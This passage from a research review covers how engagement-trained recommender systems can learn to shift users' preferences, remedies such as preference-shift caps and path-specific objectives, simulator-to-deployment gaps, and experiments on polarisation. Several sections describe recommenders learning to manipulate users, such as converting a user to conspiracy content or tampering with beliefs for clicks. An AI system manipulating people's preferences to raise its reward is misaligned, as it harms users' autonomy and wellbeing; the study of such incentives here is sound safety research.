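The penalised policy's choices matched users' initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), so it partly served people according to what they used to like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) criticises objectives based on initial preferences because a system may hold people to wishes they have outgrown.

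An objective based on people's initial wishes can even reward an assistant for changing them as people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Derek, who wants above all to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable. Judging the assistant by the preferences people would have developed without it is somewhat less rigid, but rules out helping someone develop beyond where they would have ended up anyway. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them.

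*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a hard limit on preference shifts instead of a penalty. It compares a user's preferences with the path they would have taken under a baseline policy, then caps both the change at any one step and the total over time. The cap rules out large shifts that a penalty would allow if they produced enough engagement. The designer still has to choose the baseline.

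### Errors in the learned simulator

Companies have good reason not to train on live users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon policies in the learned simulator. They then scored all the long-horizon policies both in the simulator and on the true users.

| Long-horizon policy | True combined score | Score in the simulator | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | +2.58 |
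| Unpenalised, trained in the simulator | 3.36 | 7.17 | +3.81 |
| Penalised, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | −1.18 |
| Penalised, trained in the simulator | 15.52 | 15.15 | −0.37 |

The simulator correctly separated the penalised policies from the unpenalised ones, but it overestimated the scores of both unpenalised policies. Its largest error was on the worst of the four policies, which it gave more than double its actual score.

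One of two general reasons to expect this pattern is selection. Suppose 100 policies are all worth 5 points, and a simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest simulated score will be about 7.5. Training in a simulator searches for high simulated scores, so it favours policies whose scores are too high.

The other reason is that a learned simulator is most reliable in situations like those in its training data. When a policy moves users into different situations, the simulator has to extrapolate.

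Carroll and colleagues' numbers fit the second explanation better. The unpenalised policy trained in the simulator learned only to maximise engagement, and the simulator estimated its engagement at 6.49, close to the true 6.40. Nearly all the error was in the value of its items under users' natural preferences, which the simulator estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. The policy had never been trained to increase that value. The simulator also overrated the unpenalised policy trained on true users, which had no opportunity to exploit the simulator.

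There are also signs of selection. On engagement alone, the simulator scored the unpenalised policy trained in it at 6.49 and the one trained on true users at 5.58, but their true scores were 6.40 and 7.49. A simulator is therefore unreliable for comparing a policy trained in it with one trained elsewhere. Researchers still make such comparisons. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares policies by the rewards they collect over ten turns with a learned user model, which also guided the training of one of them.

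The errors would be hard to notice after deployment. A company would see engagement of 6.40 against a forecast of 6.49 and conclude that its simulator was excellent. It could not observe what users would have wanted under random recommendations, which the simulator got badly wrong.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a different remedy. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. They calculate the reward as if the system's actions had no effect on the delicate part, instead of rewarding good changes to it or penalising bad ones.

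A path-specific objective can be illustrated with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. Under a path-specific objective, the robot evaluates its plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

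In the opening example, the objective would hold the chance of clicking on A at 0.4 when evaluating a plan. Showing B eleven times and then A nineteen times would count as 2.2 + 19 × 0.4 = 9.8 clicks, which is worse than the 12 from always showing A. The recommender could still seek long-term gains in other ways, such as by earning users' loyalty with good service, as long as the designer doesn't treat loyalty as delicate too.

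The designer also must choose which preferences to assume in this calculation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using the preferences the user would have had under a trusted policy, preferences predicted by a simple rule, or the user's existing preferences. They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, and each slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time.

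None of these methods stopped users' interests from changing. In this simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations change their interests. An accurate recommender changes them faster because it keeps showing the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive to change something delicate, such as users' interests, is enough only if it is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Interests that follow the reinforcing rule from the theoretical models aren't stable, since they run to extremes under almost any recommender.

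The experiment also helps explain why context swapping had failed. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests changed less. But it eventually made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests ended up changing more than they did without swapping.

The approach is also difficult in practice because, over several steps, its calculation combines the loyalty a user developed under the actual recommendations with the preferences they would have had under different ones. Nobody has both histories, so an experiment on real people generally can't measure the result. Researchers can calculate it in a simulator, but then the remedy is only as good as the simulator's model of how preferences would otherwise have changed. Carroll and colleagues' simulator made its largest error in predicting those changes.

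### Short horizons are not always safer

Myopic policies also change preferences. In the 2022 experiment, the myopic policy pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, though less strongly. Judged by users' initial preferences, the myopic policy scored 1.99 and the long-horizon policy scored −0.08. The difference between these scores is a better estimate of the effect of long-horizon training than the long-horizon score alone.

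Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe three ways a longer horizon can affect the incentive to influence people. It makes slower forms of influence possible and leaves more time for later gains to outweigh an early sacrifice. But it can also make the system account for the long-term drawbacks of influence.

In the paper's example of a worthwhile sacrifice, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so converting him is worthwhile once the horizon is longer than two steps. The paper generalises this in a theorem for simple cases with one irreversible change. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises people's satisfaction at each moment will cause the change when its horizon is long enough, because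 any one-off loss, however large, eventually becomes negligible.

A longer horizon may, however, make a policy less likely to show clickbait, which attracts more clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A myopic policy always shows it. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The chocolate-and-kale environment has the same structure, since a myopic policy there serves only chocolate.

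The horizon alone therefore doesn't determine whether training rewards a recommender for manipulating people. It also matters whether the downsides of influencing them come early or late, and whether the reward reflects those downsides. If a user becomes more extreme but clicks just as often, a reward based on clicks won't reflect the harm, however long the horizon.

### Was the incentive built in?

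The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers built in the incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-horizon policy would act on that incentive, and Krueger and colleagues write that the shift in their news simulation happens "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote a rule under which opposing articles entrench partisan users and never drive them away. They also chose a learning method that provably converges on the best policy, because the deep learning version used in industry might have settled on a harmless one. Given that rule and that method, one could have predicted the tampering without running the simulation.

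Kasirzadeh and Evans write that their simulation shows that a recommender *can* exploit tampering, and that it contributes less to understanding how tampering would appear in practice. This is a fair defence, because nobody programmed the three-phase strategy and the recommender was rewarded only for clicks. One such example refutes the idea that a system will manipulate people only if told to. The objection also does not undermine Krueger and colleagues' main result, because they kept the users the same and changed only the training method.

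As with the filter-bubble simulations, though, the defence doesn't support claims about how likely the effect is, and other plausible assumptions give other results. Kasirzadeh and Evans called for replications with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network. The closest to one is Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which was inspired by an earlier version of their paper. Its simulated users hold beliefs between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right). Content near their own view draws them towards it, opposing content pushes them away, and users who see too little content they like eventually leave.

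Sparr trained one recommender on ordinary clicks, with a penalty when users left. It changed users' beliefs only a little on average. Users gathered around −0.5 and 0.25, and fewer held extreme views than at the start. Another recommender was rewarded only for clicks on far-left or far-right content, and it moved users to about −0.8 or 0.8. The two recommenders had almost the same overall click rate, 60% and 59%.

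The likely reason is that Sparr's users are about equally easy to please whatever they believe. The chance of a click depends mainly on the distance between the content and the user's belief, and there is content for every belief. Polarising a user takes time, risks losing them and brings no lasting gain in clicks. Sparr changed both the users and the learning algorithm, so the thesis isn't a clean replication. But the same algorithm learned to polarise users when the reward favoured doing so, which suggests that the difference came from the incentive rather than the algorithm's ability.

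Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to have changed the original experiments' assumptions more often than they have repeated the experiments. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) drops the assumption that users passively click on whatever is recommended. As in Rossi and colleagues' news model, a passive user's opinion ends up between their original view and that of the recommended content. But a user who clicks less and less returns to their original view, and one who adjusts their clicking can keep the shift in their opinion within a limit they choose.

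*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), however, finds that users who protect their opinions by clicking less eventually stop consuming content altogether. A recommender trained on such users would lose clicks by trying to shift their opinions, so a long horizon could discourage manipulation.

Other researchers simulate users who get bored. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated users who end their sessions early when the content is too uniform. A longer horizon then rewards the recommender for offering more variety, so long-horizon training appears as a remedy for filter bubbles instead of a cause of manipulation.

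The disagreement is therefore mostly about what users are like. Long-horizon training rewards a recommender for manipulating users if some preferences are much easier to satisfy than others, if the recommender can easily shift users toward those preferences, and if users neither resist nor leave. None of these simulations measured how often those conditions hold for real people.

Manipulation is also difficult to detect in a live recommender. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that almost all popular platforms keep their systems secret, and that companies have little incentive to publicise evidence of their own manipulation. It also warns against counting every significant change in preferences as manipulation, so a platform that published data on its users' changing preferences would still have to show how and why its recommender had caused the changes.

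## Simulators fitted to user logs and tested against live deployment

Carroll and colleagues could measure the errors in their learned simulator because they had written the "true" users themselves. A company has no known model of its users to compare a simulator against, but it can try a policy on real customers. Since 2018, researchers at Alibaba, Google and Spotify have published live tests of policies they developed with simulated users, and most of the policies did well. These tests are the main direct evidence on the *simulation-to-deployment gap*, the difference between a policy's performance with simulated users and with real ones. The researchers measured clicks, listening and purchases, but none of them tested a prediction about how users' preferences would change.

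### Why a good fit to the logs is not enough

Researchers usually fit a simulator to the clicks in a company's logs, then use it to predict clicks under policies the company has never run. A simulator that predicts these clicks accurately has *counterfactual robustness*, which a close fit to the logs does not guarantee.

Suppose the old policy showed cooking videos 95% of the time and politics videos 5% of the time. Users click on 20% of the cooking videos and 25% of the politics videos. Simulator A predicts 20% and 15%, while simulator B predicts 18% and 23%. On the logs, A's predictions are off by 0.5 percentage points on average and B's by 2 points, so A looks more accurate. But A predicts more clicks for a policy that shows only cooking, while B correctly predicts more for one that shows only politics. A's error on politics videos has little effect on its average because the logs contain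 so few of them, but it would apply to every video the politics policy showed.

More data does not help if the logs leave out something that influenced the old policy. Suppose the old policy showed politics only to the fifth of users who follow the news. Those users click on it 30% of the time, and everyone else would click 5% of the time. A simulator with no information about who follows the news predicts 30% for everybody, which matches the logs perfectly. But a policy that showed politics to everybody would get a click rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, half the rate for cooking.

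Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested how well accuracy on stored data predicts a recommender's performance in use. They compared eleven recommenders in six environments, with simulated users even in the "online" part. Each recommender trained on ratings of randomly chosen items, then made recommendations and retrained on the results. In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores tended to earn higher ratings, although beyond a certain point more accuracy brought little benefit. Random sampling made this an easy test by removing the bias found in ordinary logs.

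One exception involves preference change. A recommender that showed everyone the most popular items scored almost the same offline as one that chose at random. But in an environment where exposure to a topic raises interest in it, the popularity recommender earned much higher ratings. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and users' average interest in each topic started at about 3 and finished above 4.5 for two topics. When the researchers switched off preference change, the popularity recommender did no better than the random one. The offline score could not capture this effect because the recommender created it after the offline test.

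Offline tests have also given misleading results for recommenders that real people used. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) studied a system that recommends academic papers. Matching papers by their terms looked five to fifteen times as effective as matching them by their citations in offline tests, but was only slightly more effective with real users. A company can look for offline scores that predict its live results, as the retailer OTTO did in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025). In a large live experiment, the best predictor of units sold combined a standard accuracy score with a new one the researchers designed.

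### Virtual Taobao

*Virtual-Taobao* avoided part of the logging problem by running a random policy on a slice of Taobao's live traffic. It collected about 400 million records. In each interaction, a customer sent a search request, the search engine ranked the products, and the customer bought something, turned the page or left.

The simulator has two parts. The first generates customers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network produces fake examples and a second learns to tell them from real ones. An ordinary GAN mostly produced the most common types of customer, so the researchers added one term to the training objective that rewards variety and another that penalises departures from the real mix of customer types. The second part uses similar adversarial training to imitate how customers behave. It trains a simulated search engine alongside the simulated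 customers, so that the customers learn to respond to more than one fixed engine.

A powerful learning algorithm could do well in this simulator and poorly on the real site. The researchers had noticed that the simulator was more accurate for policies similar to the old one, but they assumed that the old policy itself would not usually be available for comparison. They used the size of the engine's actions as a substitute. An action $a$ is a list of numbers that determines the ranking, and most actions in the logs were small. The engine's reward $r$ becomes

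$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \rho\,\max(\lVert a \rVert - \mu,\ 0)}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the action's length, $\mu = 0.01$ is the length at which the penalty starts, and $\rho = 1$ sets its strength. An action of length 0.51 earns two-thirds of the normal reward, and one of length 1.01 earns half. In live tests, the policy trained with this limit always sold more than the policy trained without it.

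The researchers then compared their policy with two policies trained on the same logs to imitate the rankings that led to purchases. Customers bought something on 10.1% of result pages under the simulator-trained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% under the other two. Revenue was more than 2% higher. These results are good evidence that training in a simulator can produce a useful policy, but weaker evidence about the simulator's accuracy, because the paper gives no forecast for these policies to compare with the live figures. The paper also doesn't compare the policies with Taobao's regular ranking system or state how long the live test ran.

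Simulators of this kind go out of date. The researchers trained a policy on a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over a random policy shrank. When they built the simulators with a simpler imitation method, the policy did worse than random in the simulator from a month later.

In Virtual Taobao, customers' tastes never change. A customer who moves to the next page keeps the same features and request, and a new customer arrives after they leave. Yu and colleagues criticise the simulator as static for a similar reason.

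### SlateQ on YouTube

Ie and colleagues developed SlateQ with hand-written users instead of fitted ones. The average engagement per session shows how much the policies lost when users scanned the slate from the top, contrary to the choice model in training:

| Policy | Users who compare the whole slate | Users who scan from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic, simple slate | 166.3 | 163.6 |
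| SARSA, simple slate | 168.4 | 166.8 |
| Q-learning, simple slate | 169.0 | 167.5 |
| Q-learning, exact slate | 174.6 | 167.6 |

SARSA is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of actions under the current policy. A simple slate contains the items with the highest individual scores, while an exact slate is the best combination according to the assumed choice model. Building the exact slate instead of the simple one gained 5.6 units when that model was right, but only 0.1 when it was wrong. The policy still did better than the myopic one when the model was wrong.

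For the live test, Ie and colleagues changed YouTube's homepage ranking to use an estimate of long-term engagement instead of immediate engagement. They kept the same network design and input features to make the comparison with the existing myopic system fair. The new policy learned from YouTube's logs through SARSA, not from simulated users, so it could not exploit simulator errors. Over three weeks, users who received it spent significantly more time engaged than those with the existing system. The paper shows the size of the gain only in a chart.

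The simulator had therefore correctly predicted which of the two kinds of policy would do better, but not necessarily why. In simulation, the gains came from shifting users' interests towards high-quality topics. The live experiment did not measure interests, so the real users may instead have found better videos, developed a habit or responded in some other way.

### Spotify's playlist generator

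*Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues, 2023) compared simulated scores with live results for several policies. The system builds a playlist from a pool of tracks, such as indie pop. To collect training data, the researchers randomly shuffled the songs in real listening sessions and recorded how much of each track people played. A model fitted to these records predicts whether a user will finish or skip a track. The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning agent on this model and rewarded it for choosing tracks that the simulated user would probably finish.

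The agent was trained with one model and scored with a second, which also takes into account the earlier tracks in the session and the user's responses to them. An agent that exploits a peculiarity of the first model should gain less from doing so when the second scores it. The check is less likely to catch errors that both models learned from the same kind of data.

The live A/B test lasted a week and covered 2 million users. One group received playlists from Spotify's existing system. The other groups received playlists generated by the agent, ordered at random, ranked by the similarity between user and track, or ranked directly by the first model's predictions.

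Tomasi and colleagues call the correlation between simulated and live performance strong, but it covers only these four experimental policies, and they report no coefficient. The simulator gave the agent and the direct ranking almost the same score, so it effectively predicted only that the random order would come last and the similarity ranking third. A random guess would get this right one time in twelve, and most engineers would probably have guessed the same order without a simulator. The researchers also rescaled the simulated scores in several steps because sessions fell into two groups, those with most tracks finished and those with most skipped. Such choices leave some room to improve the apparent fit.

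The agent's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of Spotify's existing system, which the researchers treat as a success. But the estimated difference in completed tracks per session was +10%, with a 95% confidence interval from −27% to +47%. The agent could have been much worse or much better, so the test did not establish that the two were equally good.

Tomasi and colleagues also used the relationship between the four policies' simulated and live scores to forecast the live result for a fifth policy, an agent trained on the more detailed model. They predicted an improvement but did not report testing the agent live.

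### YouTube Music onboarding

The most detailed comparison of predicted and live numbers comes from YouTube Music, which shows new users a series of artists and asks them to pick the ones they like. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, simulated this process to decide which artists to show. Live trials are especially risky here because each person joins only once, so there is no second chance after a bad first experience.

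New users have no listening history, so the researchers inferred earlier users' tastes from the artists those users played most in their first weeks on the service. They fitted one neural network to generate similar sets of favourite artists. A second network takes a simulated user's favourites and predicts whether that user selects each artist offered and whether they continue or stop.

This method assumes that later listening reveals the tastes people had when they joined. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the artists people select affect their first recommendations, and therefore what they listen to. They expect the effect to weaken as people search and explore. The problem is more serious for research on preference change, because the model would record any taste that YouTube Music had created as one the user had from the start.

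Each simulated user has a test account and uses the same servers and content as a real user. A separate data store keeps the simulated selections from affecting anyone else's recommendations. This arrangement follows the principle that developers should run the same code in simulation and in production, which Booking.com researchers Bernardi, Batra and Bruscantini argue for in *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021). Most simulation toolkits require developers to rewrite their algorithms, so the version they test may differ from the version they launch.

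The first test concerned a new policy that favoured artists the user was likely to select. Hsu and colleagues recommend training simulated users on logs from several policies, but for this test they used only the previous policy's logs. The table shows the predicted and actual changes relative to that policy, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
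| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer to the post-launch figures than the live experiment did, without affecting users. However, its narrow intervals cover only chance variation among simulated users. Simulating more users would narrow the intervals without making the model more accurate. The post-launch comparison also depends on nothing else having changed over time.

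Hsu and colleagues attribute the success to varied training data and a new policy that was not radically different from the old one. They then used the simulator to choose the best of three further versions. It predicted a 1.15% increase in the selection rate for the chosen version, and the increase in a live experiment was 2.06% (0.20% to 3.92%). The company launched that version.

In a harder test, the simulator ranked three settings of $\lambda$, a parameter that controls how widely the policy explores different kinds of artists. For $\lambda$ = 0.001, 0.05 and 0.2, it predicted changes in selections of +0.07%, +0.84% and +2.35%. In a large live experiment, the changes were −0.12%, +0.75% and +0.79%. The simulator's order matched the live order, while three smaller experiments, each using a third of the live data, gave three different orders. But a random guess would match one time in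 six, and the live results for the top two settings differed by only 0.04 percentage points, far less than the margins of error.

The simulator did worse on the number of artists shown. It predicted the largest increase for $\lambda$ = 0.001, but the live figure was highest for 0.2 and the other two values tied. The paper gives a different order for the live results, which contradicts its own figures, but the simulator's order matches neither.

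Hsu and colleagues point out that underestimating a policy can be worse than overestimating it. A live test soon exposes a policy the simulator has overrated, but if the simulator underrates a good policy, the company may discard it and never discover the mistake. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally testing policies that look inferior in simulation, which would also show how often the simulator is wrong.

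### Methods for closing the gap

Debiased simulators correct for bias in logged ratings by reweighting them, much as off-policy evaluation does. *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation* (2022) used a method called SOFA to build two such simulators, one from ratings by 15,400 Yahoo users and another from a shopping dataset with 290 users. These were the only public datasets the researchers knew of that also contained ratings of randomly selected items, which allow an unbiased check. However, those ratings can't show how people respond to a long run of recommendations.

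Another option is to keep correcting the simulated users during training. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) fits a user model to logs, trains a policy on it and then adjusts the model again, on the grounds that a perfect initial model is hard to obtain. Sim2Rec instead trains a policy on a set of simulators with different patterns of user behaviour, so that the policy learns to adapt to the users it meets. This helps if real users resemble some of the simulated ones. If every simulator keeps tastes fixed, the policy won't be prepared for users whose tastes change, even if the simulators differ in other ways.

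Robotics researchers have used similar methods to transfer policies from simulation to the physical world. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021) described this approach as workable for recommenders but noted that it had succeeded mainly on simpler tasks.

Bernardi and colleagues see simulation as a complement to estimates from logs and to live experiments, which a company can run only a few of at once. They favour simulators that infer as much as possible from real data and leave developers to specify only the assumptions and changes they want to study. Their paper sets out design principles but reports no live test of a simulator.

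### A simulator that predicts mood

Most log-based simulators predict behaviour, but a recent one also predicts how people say they feel. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for LUCID, a company whose music apps serve people with dementia as well as people who want to relax or concentrate. Users report their mood before and after a session. Chan and colleagues consider it unethical to try untested policies on people who may be unable to skip a song or report distress, so they trained their policy entirely on simulated listeners.

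The data came from 939 users and 8,784 sessions. For users outside the training data, the model explained about 43% of the variation in how pleasant they felt after a session and 38% in how energised they felt. Chan and colleagues argue that this is accurate enough to rank songs by their effect on mood.

In their own tests, removing the recommended song from the model's inputs lowered the first figure only from 42.6% to 40.0% and did not change the second. When they removed users' feedback, including earlier mood reports, the model lost almost all its accuracy on both. It therefore predicts mood mainly from information about the person. A model can do this well and still be poor at estimating what difference a song makes, which is the estimate a recommender needs.

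The researchers limited exploitation of the simulator by penalising the new policy for departing from a copy of the old one. The new policy raised predicted pleasantness by 4.0% and predicted energy by 3.7%. A policy without this safeguard, which always chose the song with the best prediction, scored far higher but used only about 0.2% of the catalogue. Those songs may be unusually effective, or the model may overrate them. The simulated results don't show whether the safer policy's gains are real, because the researchers used the same model to train and score it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and say live evaluation under clinical supervision is still to come.

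### What the live tests measured

The published tests differ in how far they checked the simulator itself.

| System | Live outcome | Length of live test | Simulator's predictions compared with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Taobao | Purchases and revenue | Not stated | None for the trained policies |
| SlateQ | Engagement time | Three weeks | Which of two kinds of policy is better |
| Spotify | Tracks completed | One week | Relative performance of four policies |
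| YouTube Music | Artists selected and shown while joining | Not stated | Size of changes and order of policies |

None of these studies measured people's preferences before and after exposure to different policies. LUCID's mood reports come closest to measuring an internal state, but mood is not the same as preference, and all the reports came from sessions under the old policy.

The published successes are also likely to be unrepresentative. The companies that built the systems ran the tests, and they have little reason to publish cases where a simulator misled them. If twenty teams each used a simulator that was no better than a coin toss at choosing between two policies, about ten would still have a success to report. The published cases show that simulation can help with some decisions, but nobody can estimate from them how often it fails.

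Several of the successes also depended on staying close to familiar behaviour. The Taobao researchers penalised extreme actions, and Hsu and colleagues mostly compared variations on policies already in use. These precautions make sense for a company that wants a modest improvement, but a policy that learned to manipulate people might depart much further from the logs.

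## What experiments and audits with real users found

To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have asked users for their ratings, policy opinions and feelings about political opponents, as well as tracking clicks and purchases. One of these outcomes can change without the others. A feed might change what someone watches but not what they believe, or make them angry for an afternoon without affecting what they want to see next month.

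### Ratings that follow the prediction

Many sites display a predicted rating next to an item. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested in three laboratory experiments whether such predictions change how much people say they like something. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching. Their ratings moved towards the displayed prediction, an effect known as anchoring. The effect was linear, so doubling the distortion in the prediction roughly doubled the shift.

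Suppose a system predicts four stars for a programme that a viewer would otherwise give three, and the prediction pulls the rating halfway, to 3.5. The system then learns from a rating that partly reflects its own prediction. If it displays 3.5 for the next similar programme, the viewer gives 3.25, and the error keeps halving. Anchoring alone therefore delays the correction but doesn't prevent it. In Kalimeris and colleagues' amplification model, by contrast, the user's response overshoots the prediction and their taste becomes extreme. The experiments do supply a way for the system's estimate to reach the user, which Curmei and colleagues found missing from that model.

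The ratings were given straight after viewing, so they can't show whether anyone wanted different programmes later. Correcting biased ratings afterwards is also difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested an algorithm that adjusted ratings known to be biased and found the approach "very problematic", most likely because anchoring varies so much between users and items.

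### Users who learn slowly

In 2015, Henning Hohnhold and colleagues at Google described a way to measure changes in users that build up during a long experiment. They showed two groups of searchers different ads for an extended period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in click rates had to come from what people had learned. People became less likely to click on ads in general after seeing poor ones, and more likely after seeing good ones. Google later halved the number of ads in its mobile search results.

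This is the closest human parallel to the chocolate-and-kale environment, where appealing but unsatisfying content slowly reduces later engagement. A short A/B test can favour the wrong policy because extra ads bring in more clicks before people learn to ignore them.

In 2018, Mark Wilhelm and colleagues reported on re-ranking YouTube's homepage so that very similar videos were less likely to appear together. User satisfaction, which they judged from viewing, rose in both the short and long term. This fits models in which people tire of repetition, but more viewing doesn't show that anyone's tastes broadened.

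### Bots with real viewing histories

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) asked whether the recommender leads people to more partisan videos than they would choose themselves. They took viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed recommendations, with one choosing the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video, and one a random homepage video.

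The researchers repeated this for 125 people, 93 of whom had watched a lot of far-right content. The bots that followed recommendations saw less partisan videos on average than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The gap didn't change with the number of steps, so there was no sign of a "rabbit hole" in which recommendations become steadily more extreme. An experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

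In a second experiment, bots with a far-right viewing history switched to the videos a centrist had watched. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences are the main determinant of what they watch. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that someone who switched to following recommendations blindly would see less partisan content. The person's real viewing already reflected months or years of using YouTube, including any tastes and subscriptions that earlier recommendations had encouraged. The comparison treats these as the person's own preferences.

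The bots also didn't choose among recommendations as a partisan would. If one in ten sidebar videos is far-right, a bot that clicks at random watches far-right videos 10% of the time, while a person who looks for them can watch nothing else. A recommender can therefore keep someone supplied with extreme videos even if most of its suggestions are moderate.

A bot has no opinions that a video could change, so an audit like this measures exposure only.

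### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured opinions in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* by building a site that resembled YouTube and recruiting 8,883 people across four experiments. Allison Chaney, one of the researchers, had earlier used a simulation to argue that feedback loops make users too alike.

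In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Participants answered questions about the issue a week beforehand and again after watching for an average of 23 minutes.

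The slanted system changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under the balanced system, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But it hardly changed people's opinions. Only two of the many comparisons showed a significant effect on policy attitudes, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video also moved right, by 0.05.

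The difference between the two systems was smaller than it sounds. Someone who picks at random from the slanted system has a 75% chance of staying on the first video's side at the first choice. Choosing one video from the other side reverses the slant of the next set, so the chance falls to 63%, 56% and 53% at the following choices. The average is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system. The 6- and 12-point changes that Liu, Hu and colleagues observed amount to roughly a quarter to half of one video over four choices. Such a small change in viewing is unlikely to have changed many minds about gun control.

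The first video had more influence. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then received slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This suggests that the survey could detect persuasion.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole idea directly. Instead of choosing videos, participants watched a fixed sequence about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase in extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions.

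These results are strong evidence that YouTube doesn't quickly radicalise ordinary viewers, but, as Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge, much weaker evidence about the effects of years of use.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Simulators usually infer preferences from choices, but people don't always value what they engage with. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Two of the researchers, Carroll and Dragan, had also worked on simulating induced preference shifts.

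Participants rated every tweet. The table gives the difference in ratings between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings vary.

| Rating | Algorithm compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about opponents after reading | −0.17 SD |
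| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm, but participants liked the algorithm's political selections less. A simulator that treats engagement as preference would count those selections as a success.

As an alternative to engagement ranking, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and ranked them by what that person said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but hostility fell mainly because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences are therefore an imperfect target too, at least when the choice is limited to about 20 tweets, half of them or so selected by an engagement algorithm.

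The survey recorded reactions to single tweets on one occasion. Readers felt worse about opponents just after reading a hostile tweet, but this effect might add up over time or wear off within the hour.

### Changing how people feel about opponents

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) followed people for longer and changed what they saw. *Science* published the final version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the study, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign. After three days without changes, the extension re-ranked their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political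 violence.

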